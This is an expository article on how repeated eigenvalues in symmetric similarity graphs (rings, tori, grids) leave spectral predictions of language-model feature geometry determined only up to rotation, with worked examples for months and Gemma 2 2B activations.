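# Repeated eigenvalues and the rotation ambiguity in spectral predictions of feature geometry

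## From a graph of related concepts to predicted coordinates

A language model represents each word it reads as a vector, a list of numbers. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. Each vector marks a point in a space with that many dimensions, and the points for related words often form simple shapes. For example, the twelve months lie near a circle, and the years of recent history lie along a curved line. Several theories derive these shapes from a matrix of how strongly each pair of words is associated in the training data. The matrix's eigenvectors give the predicted coordinates of the words. Their shared claim, that learned representations follow the leading eigenvectors of such a matrix, is the *spectral account*. This account has a difficulty when the associations are very symmetric, as they are around a ring, because two or more eigenvectors then share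 an eigenvalue and the matrix determines them only up to a rotation.

### Graphs, Laplacians and energy

A similarity graph has one node for each concept and an edge between any two associated concepts, weighted by the strength of the association. The weights form a symmetric matrix A, where A_ij is the weight between concepts i and j. The sum of row i is the total weight at node i, and D is the diagonal matrix of these totals. The graph Laplacian is L = D − A.

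Now give every node a number and collect the numbers in a vector x. Entry i of Lx is the sum of A_ij(x_i − x_j) over all j, so L compares each node with its neighbours. Multiplying by x once more gives

xᵀLx = sum over edges of A_ij (x_i − x_j)²,

which is the Dirichlet energy of x. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) derives the identity by expanding the square: D supplies the squared terms and A the cross terms. The energy is small when strongly linked nodes carry similar numbers, and on a connected graph it is zero only when all the numbers are equal. Some papers sum over ordered pairs, which counts every edge twice and doubles the energy without changing which vectors minimise it.

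An eigenvector of a matrix L is a non-zero vector v that the matrix only rescales, so Lv = λv, where the factor λ is the eigenvalue. A symmetric matrix with n rows has a set of n mutually perpendicular eigenvectors of length 1. When L is the Laplacian, the energy of each of these eigenvectors is its eigenvalue, because vᵀLv = λ. Any other vector of length 1 is a mixture of these eigenvectors, with coefficients c_k whose squares sum to 1, and its energy is the sum of c_k²λ_k, a weighted average of the eigenvalues. Setting aside the constant vector, which has energy 0 and carries no information, this average is lowest when all the weight is on the second-smallest eigenvalue, so the smoothest non-constant way to number the nodes is an eigenvector with that eigenvalue.

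The lecture notes *Spectral Graph Drawing* turn this into a method for drawing a graph. They treat each edge as a spring whose stiffness equals its weight, and place node i at the point given by row i of a matrix R. The total energy of the springs is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of RᵀLR. Without constraints, the springs would pull every node to one point, so the notes require each column of R to sum to zero and the columns to be perpendicular with length 1. For a drawing in m dimensions, the lowest possible energy is then λ₂ + … + λ_(m+1), with the eigenvalues in increasing order, and using the corresponding eigenvectors as the columns of R achieves it. In two dimensions, node i goes to the point (v₂(i), v₃(i)). This is the *spectral embedding* of the graph. The notes add that RQ has the same energy as R for any orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation or reflection). The eigenvectors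 are therefore a convenient choice of axes, but not the only one that minimizes the energy.

### A path of four nodes

Take four nodes in a row, with edges of weight 1 between neighbours. The Laplacian is

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The row looks the same from either end, so we only need to try vectors that are unchanged by reversal, (p, q, q, p), and vectors that change sign, (p, q, −q, −p). For the first kind, Lv = λv reduces to p − q = λp and q − p = λq, so (1 − λ)² = 1 and λ is 0 or 2. For the second kind, it reduces to p − q = λp and 3q − p = λq, so (1 − λ)(3 − λ) = 1 and λ is 2 − √2 or 2 + √2.

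| Eigenvalue | Eigenvector of length 1 | Energy on the three edges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 + 0 + 0 |
| 0.586 | (0.653, 0.271, −0.271, −0.653) | 0.146 + 0.293 + 0.146 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 1 + 0 + 1 |
| 3.414 | (0.271, −0.653, 0.653, −0.271) | 0.854 + 1.707 + 0.854 |

*Evolution of Conditional Entropy for Diffusion Dynamics on Graphs* (2025) gives a general formula that produces the same values. A path of N nodes has eigenvalues 2(1 − cos(π(k − 1)/N)) for k = 1 to N, and its eigenvectors are cosine waves sampled at the nodes. Each increase of 1 in k adds half a wave along the path and raises the energy.

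The spectral embedding uses the second and third rows of the table as coordinates. It places the nodes at (0.653, 0.5), (0.271, −0.5), (−0.271, −0.5) and (−0.653, 0.5). The straight path becomes a U because the second coordinate has to be perpendicular to the first, and the smoothest pattern that meets this condition separates the ends from the middle. All four eigenvalues differ, so using the eigenvectors as axes always gives this U or its mirror image.

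### From word counts to coordinates

So far the graph has been a given. For words, the obvious source of weights is text itself. Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the probability that words i and j appear together within a short stretch of text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, work with the normalised co-occurrence matrix

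M*_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / (½(P_ij + P_iP_j)).

The entry is 0 for two words that co-occur as often as chance predicts, and 1 for two words that co-occur three times as often as that. Entries always lie between −2 and 2. Near zero, they approximately equal log(P_ij/(P_iP_j)), the pointwise mutual information used in earlier work on word vectors.

Write Φ for the matrix whose columns are the eigenvectors of M*, and Λ for the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, largest in size first. The spectral account in its sharpest form is the formula

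W_iμ = Φ_iμ √|Λ_μμ|.

The μ-th coordinate of word i is the i-th entry of the μ-th eigenvector, times the square root of the magnitude of that eigenvector's eigenvalue. The eigenvector gives the coordinate's pattern across words, and the eigenvalue sets the pattern's amplitude.

The formula comes from how word embedding models learn. These simple models, of which word2vec is the best known, assign each word one fixed vector based on its neighbours in text. Karkada, Simon, Bahri and DeWeese showed in 2025 that training word2vec approximately amounts to adjusting W to make WWᵀ as close as possible to M*. The entries of WWᵀ are the inner products between word vectors, so training fits these inner products to co-occurrence. When the vectors have d dimensions, the best achievable match keeps only the d largest positive eigenvalues of M*. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges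 from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to taxonomies of words, where raising d adds progressively finer distinctions.

In practice, word2vec keeps two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context. Negative eigenvalues then contribute too, which is why the formula contains an absolute value. On Wikipedia, they are about as numerous as the positive ones. With two sets of vectors, the training objective determines W only up to an invertible linear map, and Karkada and colleagues recover the formula only by assuming a particular relation between the two sets at the start of training.

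The other qualification is that Karkada and colleagues obtained their Wikipedia embeddings by computing the eigenvectors of M* directly, for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, and inserting them into the formula. The agreement between predicted and measured shapes in those embeddings therefore tests their assumptions about word counts but not the formula. Their comparison with Gemma 2 2B is more informative, because large language models are not trained by factorising M*.

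To study a small family such as the months, one takes the rows of W for those words, subtracts their average and finds the *principal components*. The first principal component is the direction along which the points vary most, the second is the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. If M* has no negative eigenvalues and the vectors have enough dimensions, the inner products between the month vectors, before the average is subtracted, equal the entries of the twelve-by-twelve block of M* for the months. The eigenvectors of the centred block, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue as before, then give the months' coordinates along their principal components.

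For example, suppose four words lie in a row and M* has entries 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ for words zero, one, two and three steps apart. After centring, the leading eigenvector is (2, 1, −1, −2)/√10 with eigenvalue 1, and the next is (1, −1, −1, 1)/2 with eigenvalue 9/16. The predicted points are (0.632, 0.375), (0.316, −0.375), (−0.316, −0.375) and (−0.632, 0.375). They again form a U, flatter than before because the second coordinate is multiplied by √(9/16) = 0.75. The first eigenvector is close but not equal to the Laplacian's (0.653, 0.271, −0.271, −0.653), because words at the ends have fewer near neighbours than words in the middle, and this affects the two matrices differently.

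### Why a ring needs only one set of eigenvectors

A ring has no ends, and there the agreement is exact. Place n words evenly around it and let M_ij depend only on the distance between i and j, through some function C. Every row of the matrix is then the row above shifted by one place; such a matrix is *circulant*. Try as an eigenvector the wave v_j = exp(2πikj/n), where i on the right is the imaginary unit and k counts the full cycles around the ring. Moving a steps along the ring multiplies this wave by exp(2πika/n). Entry j of Mv is therefore

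sum over a of C(a) v_(j+a) = v_j × [sum over a of C(a) exp(2πika/n)].

The bracket does not depend on j, so v is an eigenvector and the bracket is its eigenvalue. The function C affects only the eigenvalue. The ring's Laplacian is also circulant, with 2 on the diagonal and −1 for each of the two neighbours, so its eigenvectors are the same waves. *Eigenvectors of graph Laplacians* (2023) gives its eigenvalues as 4 sin²(πk/n). In real numbers the waves become cosines and sines, and the cosine and sine with the same number of cycles share an eigenvalue.

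C does control the order of the waves. The Laplacian puts slow waves first because they have the least energy, whereas the embedding formula puts the waves with the largest eigenvalues in M* first. The two orders match when association fades smoothly with distance. For example, Karkada and colleagues find that when association fades exponentially over a length σ on a finely spaced ring, a wave of frequency k has amplitude √(2σ/(1 + σ²k²)), which falls as k grows.

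*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument from rings to any finite group of symmetries and tests it on the chords of 371 Bach chorales. The chord vectors form a circle of fifths, in which neighbouring chords are seven semitones apart. Along the semitone scale, this circle is a fast wave with five cycles per octave. The Laplacian of the semitone ring would have put a different wave first.

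Other versions of the spectral account start from a graph instead of word counts. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, prove that if a set of representations minimises Dirichlet energy on a graph, its first two principal components are the spectral embedding, provided that no two of the relevant singular values (the spreads along the components) are equal. They offer this as an explanation of the shapes that form when a prompt traces a graph. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained networks only on the edges of a graph and found embeddings that reflected its overall shape, including relations between nodes that never appeared together. In the simplest description, these embeddings correspond to Laplacian eigenvectors. The pattern was cleaner in a minimal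 two-layer model than in Transformers, the architecture of current language models, and they leave its cause in deep networks as an open question.

### Shapes and directions

An analyst computes principal components from a set of points, but a network also has directions built into its weights. A neuron uses one list of weights to take a weighted sum of the entries of an incoming vector, then applies a non-linear function to the sum, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. It multiplies a second list of weights by the result and adds the product to the network's running vector. The first list is the direction the neuron reads from, and the second is the direction it writes to. Either one is called a *neuron direction*.

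A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a model that researchers train on a network's activations, the vectors the network computes as it processes text. The SAE learns a large dictionary of directions, called *SAE latents*, and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them with non-negative coefficients. Researchers often interpret latents as the concepts a network represents, so it matters whether a latent reflects the network or an arbitrary choice of axes.

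Neuron directions and SAE latents need not be perpendicular, and there can be many more of them than the space has dimensions. Two perpendicular neurons can locate a month on a circle, and so can twelve neurons that each point at one month. The embedding formula does not distinguish these arrangements because it rests on matching WWᵀ to M*, and replacing W with WQ, where Q is orthogonal, leaves every inner product unchanged: (WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WWᵀ. Karkada and colleagues call such transformations semantically irrelevant, which is right for the shape of the points. But a neuron's non-linear function acts along one particular direction, so its output changes if the points rotate while its weights stay fixed. This leaves the question of whether the spectral account, which predicts the shape of a set of points, also determines which directions the network uses.

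## Why symmetric graphs have repeated eigenvalues

When an eigenvalue of L has only one eigenvector, apart from rescaling, the spectral account predicts one pattern across the concepts, up to a change of sign. When two independent eigenvectors u and v share an eigenvalue λ, every nonzero combination au + bv is also an eigenvector, since L(au + bv) = λ(au + bv). The set of vectors that L multiplies by λ is the *eigenspace* of λ, and its dimension is the *multiplicity* of λ. An eigenvalue is *simple* if its multiplicity is 1 and *repeated* otherwise. For rings, tori and square grids, most of the repetition follows from symmetry alone, whatever the exact edge weights.

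### From a relabelling to a repeated eigenvalue

An *automorphism* is a relabelling of a graph's nodes that leaves every edge weight unchanged. On a ring of months with equal weights between neighbours, shifting every month by one place is an automorphism, and so is reversing the order of the months. If an automorphism sends each node i to π(i), then A(π(i), π(j)) = A(i, j) for every pair of nodes. Let P be the matrix that rearranges a vector's entries to match, so that (Pv)(i) = v(π(i)).

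Applying L and P in either order gives the same result:

entry i of L(Pv) = sum over j of A(i, j) [v(π(i)) − v(π(j))]

entry i of P(Lv) = sum over j of A(π(i), π(j)) [v(π(i)) − v(π(j))].

The second line is entry π(i) of Lv, with the other nodes listed as π(j) instead of j. Because π is an automorphism, the weights in the two lines agree, so LP = PL. In *Symmetry and Eigenvectors*, Chan and Godsil prove this for the matrix A, and also the converse, that every permutation matrix commuting with A comes from an automorphism.

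If v is an eigenvector with Lv = λv, then L(Pv) = P(Lv) = λ(Pv), so the rearranged vector Pv is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. P therefore maps each eigenspace to itself. If λ is simple, its eigenspace is a line, so Pv must be a multiple of v. Rearranging entries does not change a vector's length, so Pv is either v or −v. In the earlier example of the four-node path, reversing the row leaves two eigenvectors unchanged and flips the sign of the other two.

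Suppose every eigenvalue is simple. Then P²v = v for each of the n eigenvectors, and since these span the whole space, P² is the identity, meaning that applying the relabelling twice returns every node to its place. Shifting the months by one place takes twelve applications to do that, so a symmetric ring of months must have a repeated eigenvalue. The same is true of any graph with an automorphism of *order* three or more, meaning one that needs at least three applications to restore every node. Mowshowitz and, independently, Petersdorf and Sachs published this theorem in 1969, as Criscuolo, Kwok and colleagues (1977) note in *Some Connections Between the Minimal Polynomial and the Automorphism Group*.

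Brouwer and Haemers, in *Spectra of graphs*, give a version of the proof that is easier to picture. If all the eigenvalues were simple, a shift by two months would leave every eigenvector unchanged, so January and March would have equal entries in each one. Every assignment of numbers to the months is a linear combination of the eigenvectors, so it would be impossible to assign January and March different numbers, which is absurd.

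The original theorem is about the matrix A, but its proof works for any symmetric matrix that commutes with P. It therefore also applies to the Laplacian, and to the co-occurrence matrix M* whenever the word statistics have the same symmetry.

The theorem guarantees that some eigenvalue repeats, but not which one. For example, suppose a long row of nodes has three extra nodes attached to one end, each by a single edge of weight 1. Cycling the three extra nodes is an automorphism of order three. The numberings that are (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2) on those nodes and zero elsewhere are both eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1. But the smoothest patterns run along the whole row, and their eigenvalues are far below 1 and do not repeat. A two-dimensional spectral embedding would use only these patterns, so the repetition would not affect it.

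### How a symmetry group sets minimum multiplicities

The automorphisms of a graph form a group, because composing two of them gives another automorphism and each has an inverse. If the columns of a matrix U are an orthonormal basis for an eigenspace of dimension m, then each automorphism P turns every column into a linear combination of the columns, so PU = UR for some m-by-m orthogonal matrix R. Composing automorphisms corresponds to multiplying their matrices R. A family of matrices with this property is called a *representation* of the group.

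A representation is *irreducible* if the space it acts on contains no smaller subspace, apart from the zero vector, that every automorphism maps to itself. Turning a plane by 120 degrees moves every line through the origin to a different line, so the plane has no such subspace. If an eigenspace contains a non-zero vector from an irreducible piece of dimension d, it also contains every copy of that vector rearranged by an automorphism. These copies span the piece, so the eigenvalue has multiplicity at least d.

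The eight symmetries of a square are four rotations (including the identity) and four reflections. They have five irreducible representations. Four have dimension 1, and in them each symmetry multiplies a vector by 1 or −1. The fifth has dimension 2, and in it the symmetries rotate and reflect a plane just as they do the square. So on a graph with the symmetry of a square, the symmetry can force an eigenvalue to have multiplicity 2 but no higher.

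The number of irreducible pieces depends only on how the group moves the nodes, so one can count them without knowing the edge weights. The weights determine the eigenvalue of each piece and how pieces of the same type mix. Criscuolo and colleagues prove that the number of distinct eigenvalues never exceeds the number of pieces. If a graph has fewer distinct eigenvalues than pieces, its symmetry does not explain all of the repetition among its eigenvalues.

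Simple eigenvalues are especially rare when every node is equivalent to every other, as on a ring or a torus. Such a graph is called *vertex-transitive*, meaning that for any two nodes, some automorphism carries one to the other. If v is an eigenvector with a simple eigenvalue, each automorphism multiplies v by 1 or −1, so all entries of v have the same size and we can rescale v so that every entry is 1 or −1. If all edges have weight 1 and v has the opposite sign at ℓ of node i's neighbours, then (Lv)(i) = 2ℓv(i), so the eigenvalue is the even integer 2ℓ. Unless v is constant, its entries must also sum to zero, so the number of nodes must be even. Chan and Godsil attribute this result to Petersdorf and Sachs.

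*Eigenvalues of Cayley graphs* (2018) describes a sharper bound due to Sachs and Stiebitz. If a vertex-transitive graph has 2^e × m nodes, where m is odd, then it has at most 2^e simple eigenvalues, and exactly one if e = 0. A graph of twelve fully interchangeable concepts therefore has at most four simple eigenvalues out of twelve, because 12 = 2^2 × 3.

### The ring

The ring of n nodes has only one or two. Its eigenvalues, 4 sin²(πk/n) for a wave with k cycles, can also be written as 2 − 2cos(2πk/n), which is the same for k and n − k. For n = 12 the full list is:

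| k | Eigenvalue | Multiplicity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 11 | 0.268 | 2 |
| 2 and 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 and 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 and 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 and 7 | 3.732 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 |

The two simple eigenvalues belong to the constant vector and to the vector that alternates between 1 and −1. A ring with an odd number of nodes cannot have an alternating vector, so only the constant vector has a simple eigenvalue. The symmetry group of the twelve-node ring has 12 rotations and 12 reflections, and it divides the twelve-dimensional space into seven irreducible pieces, two lines and five planes. The table has seven distinct eigenvalues, one for each piece, so symmetry accounts for every repetition.

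All circulant matrices share these waves. If the word counts followed the same pattern for every month, Karkada and colleagues' matrix M* for the months would therefore have the same pairs, but with different eigenvalues. Real counts follow such a pattern only approximately, so the two members of a pair have slightly different eigenvalues.

A circle also needs both eigenvectors in a pair, one for each coordinate, so each ring should occupy two principal components. Park and colleagues observed this when they gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B prompts that linked non-neighbouring days of the week in a new ring. The usual weekly ring remained in the first two principal components of the model's activations, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

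### The torus

A torus joins two rings. Each node has a position on both, as a timestamp has a month and an hour, and an edge changes one position by a single step. This is an example of a *product* of graphs. Spielman (2004), in *Spectral Graph Theory and its Applications*, proves that the Laplacian eigenvalues of a product are all the sums λ + μ of an eigenvalue from each factor, and that the eigenvectors are the products z(u, w) = x(u)y(w) of the factors' eigenvectors. The n × n torus therefore has the eigenvalues

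4 − 2cos(2πa/n) − 2cos(2πb/n),

where a and b count the waves around the two rings.

Changing the sign of a or b leaves this value unchanged, and so does exchanging a and b. If neither a nor b is 0 or n/2, these changes give eight different waves when a and b differ and four when they are equal, so the multiplicity is 8 or 4. It is also 4 when exactly one of a and b is 0 or n/2. The symmetries of the torus (shifts, quarter turns and reflections) map the waves in each set to one another, so those waves must share an eigenvalue. The lowest non-zero eigenvalue has multiplicity 4, because the slowest wave can run around either ring and has a sine and a cosine version on each. A plot in two or three dimensions can show only part of this four-dimensional eigenspace.

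If the two rings have different lengths, exchanging a and b is no longer a symmetry, and the usual multiplicities fall to 4 and 2.

For even n, the eigenvalue 4 has a much higher multiplicity. It occurs when cos(2πa/n) + cos(2πb/n) = 0, so b must be n/2 + a or n/2 − a, up to multiples of n. Each a gives two values of b, except that a = 0 and a = n/2 give one each. The multiplicity is therefore 2(n − 2) + 2 = 2n − 2.

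On the 8 × 8 torus, the eigenvalue 4 has multiplicity 14. The shifts, turns and reflections divide these 14 dimensions into three irreducible pieces, of dimensions 2, 4 and 8. The pieces share an eigenvalue because the eigenvalues of an even ring are symmetric about 2, not because the torus's symmetries require it. For every wave on the ring with eigenvalue 2 + t there is another with eigenvalue 2 − t, and these eigenvalues add up to 4.

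Other coincidences depend on n. On a 12 × 12 torus, the waves with (a, b) = (0, 4) have eigenvalue 4 − 2 + 1 = 3, and those with (2, 3) have eigenvalue 4 − 1 − 0 = 3. Symmetry alone would give two eigenvalues with multiplicities 4 and 8, but because cos 60° is exactly ½, they coincide and the eigenvalue 3 has multiplicity 12.

We can call a repeated eigenvalue accidental only after checking the graph's whole automorphism group. The 4 × 4 torus has the eigenvalue 4 with multiplicity 6. Its 128 shifts, turns and reflections split that eigenspace into irreducible pieces of dimensions 2 and 4, so they don't explain the full sixfold repetition. But the torus is also the graph of the four-dimensional cube, because a ring of four nodes is the product of two single edges. The cube has 384 automorphisms, and under this larger group the whole eigenspace is irreducible. Symmetry therefore forces the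 sixfold repetition, through automorphisms that are not visible when the graph is drawn as a torus.

### The square grid

A 4 × 4 grid without wrap-around edges is the product of two four-node paths, whose eigenvalues are 0, 0.586, 2 and 3.414. Write (i, j) for the product of path eigenvector i across the grid and path eigenvector j down it, where i and j run from 0 to 3 and count half-waves. Adding the path eigenvalues gives:

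| | j = 0 | j = 1 | j = 2 | j = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i = 0 | 0 | 0.586 | 2 | 3.414 |
| i = 1 | 0.586 | 1.172 | 2.586 | 4 |
| i = 2 | 2 | 2.586 | 4 | 5.414 |
| i = 3 | 3.414 | 4 | 5.414 | 6.828 |

In the 4 × 4 grid, the lowest non-zero eigenvalue, 0.586, occurs twice, and 4 occurs three times. Spielman notes that the lowest non-zero eigenvalue of any n × n grid occurs twice, with one eigenvector that varies only across the grid and another that varies only down it. Plotting the grid with these two eigenvectors as coordinates gives a square.

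The exchange of rows and columns explains the pair (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the table, but the pair (0, 2) and (2, 0) has a different cause.

The pattern (1, 0) has one half-wave across the grid. Reflecting the grid left to right flips the pattern's sign, while reflecting it top to bottom leaves the pattern unchanged. Rotating the pattern by a quarter turn swaps the effects of the two reflections. A non-zero vector cannot be both unchanged and flipped by the same reflection, so the rotated pattern is a linearly independent eigenvector and the eigenvalue must repeat. This argument uses only the square's symmetry and applies whenever one of i and j is even and the other odd.

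Both reflections leave (0, 2) and (2, 0) unchanged. We can replace these two patterns with their sum and difference. A quarter turn leaves the sum unchanged and multiplies the difference by −1, so each spans a one-dimensional piece. The square's symmetry allows these two pieces to have different eigenvalues.

We can separate them by breaking the product structure while keeping the square's symmetry. Eight edges join the grid's four inner nodes to the nodes along its sides. If we double the weights of these edges, the grid keeps all eight symmetries but is no longer a product of two paths. The repeated eigenvalues change as follows.

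| Patterns | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), (1, 0) | 0.586, 0.586 | 0.680, 0.680 |
| (0, 2), (2, 0) | 2, 2 | 2.438, 3 |
| (1, 2), (2, 1) | 2.586, 2.586 | 2.868, 2.868 |
| (0, 3), (3, 0) | 3.414, 3.414 | 4.254, 4.254 |
| (1, 3), (3, 1), (2, 2) | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 5, 6.562 |
| (2, 3), (3, 2) | 5.414, 5.414 | 8.199, 8.199 |

Every eigenvalue labeled by one even and one odd number stays repeated, and all the other repetitions disappear. The labels in the last column only show where each group of eigenvalues went, because the new eigenvectors are no longer simple products. This agrees with the count of irreducible pieces, since the square's symmetries divide the sixteen-dimensional space into eight lines and four planes. The altered grid has twelve distinct eigenvalues, the most its symmetry allows, while the original has nine.

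In the original grid, (0, 2) and (2, 0) have the same eigenvalue because L is the sum of two parts, one that compares nodes only across the grid and one that compares them only down it. The first part multiplies (2, 0) by 2 and the second multiplies it by 0. The reverse is true for (0, 2), so both eigenvalues are 2. If the weights along the paths change, the two eigenvalues remain equal to each other as long as the across and down paths are identical.

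The triple eigenvalue 4 is more fragile, because it also depends on 0.586 + 3.414 being equal to 2 + 2. If the middle edge of both paths has weight 2, the path eigenvalues become 0, 0.764, 2 and 5.236. The patterns (0, 2) and (2, 0) still share the eigenvalue 2, but (1, 3) and (3, 1) now have the eigenvalue 6, while (2, 2) stays at 4.

The grid has more repeated eigenvalues than its symmetry requires, and the excess grows with the size of the grid. A 32 × 32 grid has 1,024 nodes, and its symmetry would allow 768 distinct eigenvalues, but it has only 513. *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning* (Lim, Robinson and colleagues, 2022), a paper about neural networks that take eigenvectors as input, also reports this figure of 513.

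For concepts on a grid, the distinction affects which repeated eigenvalues to expect in data. If the association between two concepts depends on the straight-line distance between them, the matrix has the symmetry of the square, so (0, 1) and (1, 0) still share an eigenvalue. But if the association fades exponentially with this distance, for example, it does not split into a part for rows and a part for columns, and there is no reason for (0, 2) and (2, 0) to share one.

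Symmetry forces the two coordinates used in the most common kind of plot to share an eigenvalue. Park and colleagues measured Dirichlet energy on a ring of ten nodes and on a 4 × 4 grid. Both coordinates of the spectral embedding have the eigenvalue 0.382 on the ring and 0.586 on the grid. The embedding therefore determines a plane on each graph but no particular pair of axes within it.

### Symmetry without repetition, and repetition without symmetry

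A path of any length is symmetric but has no repeated eigenvalues, because each extra half-wave along it raises the eigenvalue. This is consistent with the theorem, since the path's only symmetry apart from the identity is reversal, which has order two. A graph can also have several symmetries of order two without having repeated eigenvalues. Criscuolo and colleagues give a five-node graph that is unchanged by swapping either of two pairs of nodes, or both pairs at once, and its matrix A has five distinct eigenvalues.

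A graph whose symmetries all have order two can still have repeated eigenvalues. For example, a grid of two rows and three columns has only two reflections and the half turn that combines them. Each of its eigenvalues is the sum of one eigenvalue from the two-node path (0 or 2) and one from the three-node path (0, 1 or 3), so 3 occurs twice, as 0 + 3 and as 2 + 1.

A graph with no symmetry can have even more repetition. In the 25-node *Paulus graphs*, every node has 12 neighbours, any two adjacent nodes have 5 neighbours in common, and any two non-adjacent nodes have 6. According to the web page *Paulus-Rozenfeld graphs*, fifteen graphs have these parameters, and two of them have no automorphism except the identity. Another of the fifteen, the Paley graph, has 600 automorphisms. All fifteen have the same eigenvalues. The catalogue entry *Paulus graphs* gives the eigenvalues of the matrix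 A as 12 once, 2 twelve times and −3 twelve times, so the Laplacian eigenvalues are 0, 10 and 15, with the same multiplicities.

The neighbour counts explain this. Entry (i, j) of A² is the number of two-step walks from i to j, which is 12 if i = j, 5 if the nodes are adjacent and 6 otherwise. In matrix form,

A² = 12I + 5A + 6(J − I − A) = 6I − A + 6J,

where I is the identity matrix and J is the matrix of all ones. Any vector perpendicular to the constant one satisfies Jv = 0. If it is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue θ, then θ² = 6 − θ, so θ is 2 or −3. Only two eigenvalues are available for the remaining 24 dimensions. The local counts are as regular as they would be in a very symmetric graph, and they force the repetition without any symmetry.

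No general rule identifies the graphs whose eigenvalues are all different. Harary and Schwenk posed the problem in the 1970s, and *On a Problem of Harary and Schwenk on Graphs with Distinct Eigenvalues* (2014) lists only two results on it from the following forty years, Mowshowitz's theorem and a generalisation. Even so, examples like the Paulus graphs are unusual, because a large graph formed by including each possible edge at random with a fixed probability almost certainly has no repeated eigenvalues and no symmetry.

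Graphs from real data often have repeated eigenvalues. Lim and colleagues examined seven collections of such graphs, including molecules, proteins and social networks, and in six of them most graphs had at least one repeated eigenvalue.

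## What a repeated eigenvalue fixes and what it leaves free

A program that computes eigenvectors returns one specific set even when the matrix allows more than one. For the ring of twelve months, it returns two particular waves with eigenvalue 0.268, but it may return two different waves if we list the months in another order. To tell which parts of the output come from the graph, we need to know which changes to the eigenvectors the graph allows.

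### Sign, basis and projector

If v is an eigenvector of length 1 with a simple eigenvalue, the only other eigenvector of length 1 with that eigenvalue is −v. The choice between them is called the *sign ambiguity*. For k such eigenvectors, there are 2^k equally valid combinations of signs.

For an eigenvalue of multiplicity m, let V be a matrix whose columns are m perpendicular eigenvectors of length 1, which form an orthonormal basis of the eigenspace. Lim and colleagues define the *basis ambiguity* as the freedom to replace V by VQ, where Q is any m-by-m orthogonal matrix. Every orthonormal basis V′ of the eigenspace can be written this way, because Q = VᵀV′ is orthogonal and V′ = VQ.

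The sign ambiguity is the case m = 1, because the only 1-by-1 orthogonal matrices are 1 and −1. When m = 2, Q can rotate the basis through any angle and can also reflect it. A basis of an m-dimensional eigenspace has m(m − 1)/2 free angles, which gives one for each two-dimensional eigenspace of the ring and six for the four-dimensional eigenspace of the torus's slowest waves.

One matrix stays the same through all these changes. The *projector* VVᵀ sends any vector to the nearest point of the eigenspace, and

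(VQ)(VQ)ᵀ = VQQᵀVᵀ = VVᵀ.

Lim and colleagues point out that the projector VVᵀ discards only the choice of basis. Any continuous function of V that gives the same result for every basis therefore depends only on VVᵀ.

For the ring's slowest waves, number the nodes from 0 and let the columns of V be √(2/n) cos(2πj/n) and √(2/n) sin(2πj/n). Entry (i, j) of the projector is then

(2/n)[cos(2πi/n) cos(2πj/n) + sin(2πi/n) sin(2πj/n)] = (2/n) cos(2π(i − j)/n).

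For twelve months the entries are:

| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry of VVᵀ | 0.167 | 0.144 | 0.083 | 0 | −0.083 | −0.144 | −0.167 |

Row i of V holds the coordinates of month i in the spectral embedding, so these entries are inner products between the plotted points. The diagonal entries are equal, so every month is the same distance from the centre. Neighbouring months are 30 degrees apart, because 0.144/0.167 = cos 30°. The projector therefore fixes the circle and the spacing and order of the months around it. But each entry depends only on i − j, so the matrix doesn't determine where on the circle January goes or whether the months run clockwise.

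Rotating the basis by an angle α turns the first column into √(2/n) cos(2πj/n − α), which peaks at January if α = 0, at April if α = 90°, and halfway between January and February if α = 15°. Storan and colleagues describe the months as a *torsor*, a set on which a group acts so that exactly one group element takes any given member to any other. We can say how many steps lead from March to June, but no month is naturally number zero. They prove that choosing a different starting month leaves the embedding unchanged and only swaps one permitted basis for another.

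The ring loses all information about a node's position because its nodes are all equivalent. A repeated eigenvalue alone would not cause this. The 4 × 4 grid also has a repeated lowest non-zero eigenvalue, 0.586, but the diagonal entries of its projector are 0.213 at the corners, 0.125 at the other nodes on the sides and 0.037 at the four inner nodes. The projector therefore distinguishes corners from inner nodes, but not one corner from another.

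### Orientation in activation space and axes within an eigenspace

So far the coordinates have belonged to the graph. A network also has to place the points somewhere in its activation space. Let the rows of W be the vectors for a family of words, with their average subtracted. Any such matrix has a singular value decomposition

W = ΦΛ^½Uᵀ.

Each column of Φ is a pattern across the words, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the strength of each pattern. Each column of U is the direction in activation space along which the network represents the corresponding pattern. For the months in Gemma 2 2B, Φ has 12 rows and U has 2,304. The columns of U are perpendicular and have length 1, so UᵀU is the identity matrix.

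The *Gram matrix* WWᵀ is the table of inner products between all pairs of word vectors. Multiplying out gives

WWᵀ = ΦΛ^½UᵀUΛ^½Φᵀ = ΦΛΦᵀ.

U cancels out of the Gram matrix, so two networks can have the same Gram matrix but have their circles of months in entirely different planes. Specifying two perpendicular unit vectors in 2,304 dimensions takes 4,605 independent numbers, and the Gram matrix determines none of them. The same is true when every eigenvalue is simple, as with the four-node path, whose U-shaped curve could lie in any plane of the activation space.

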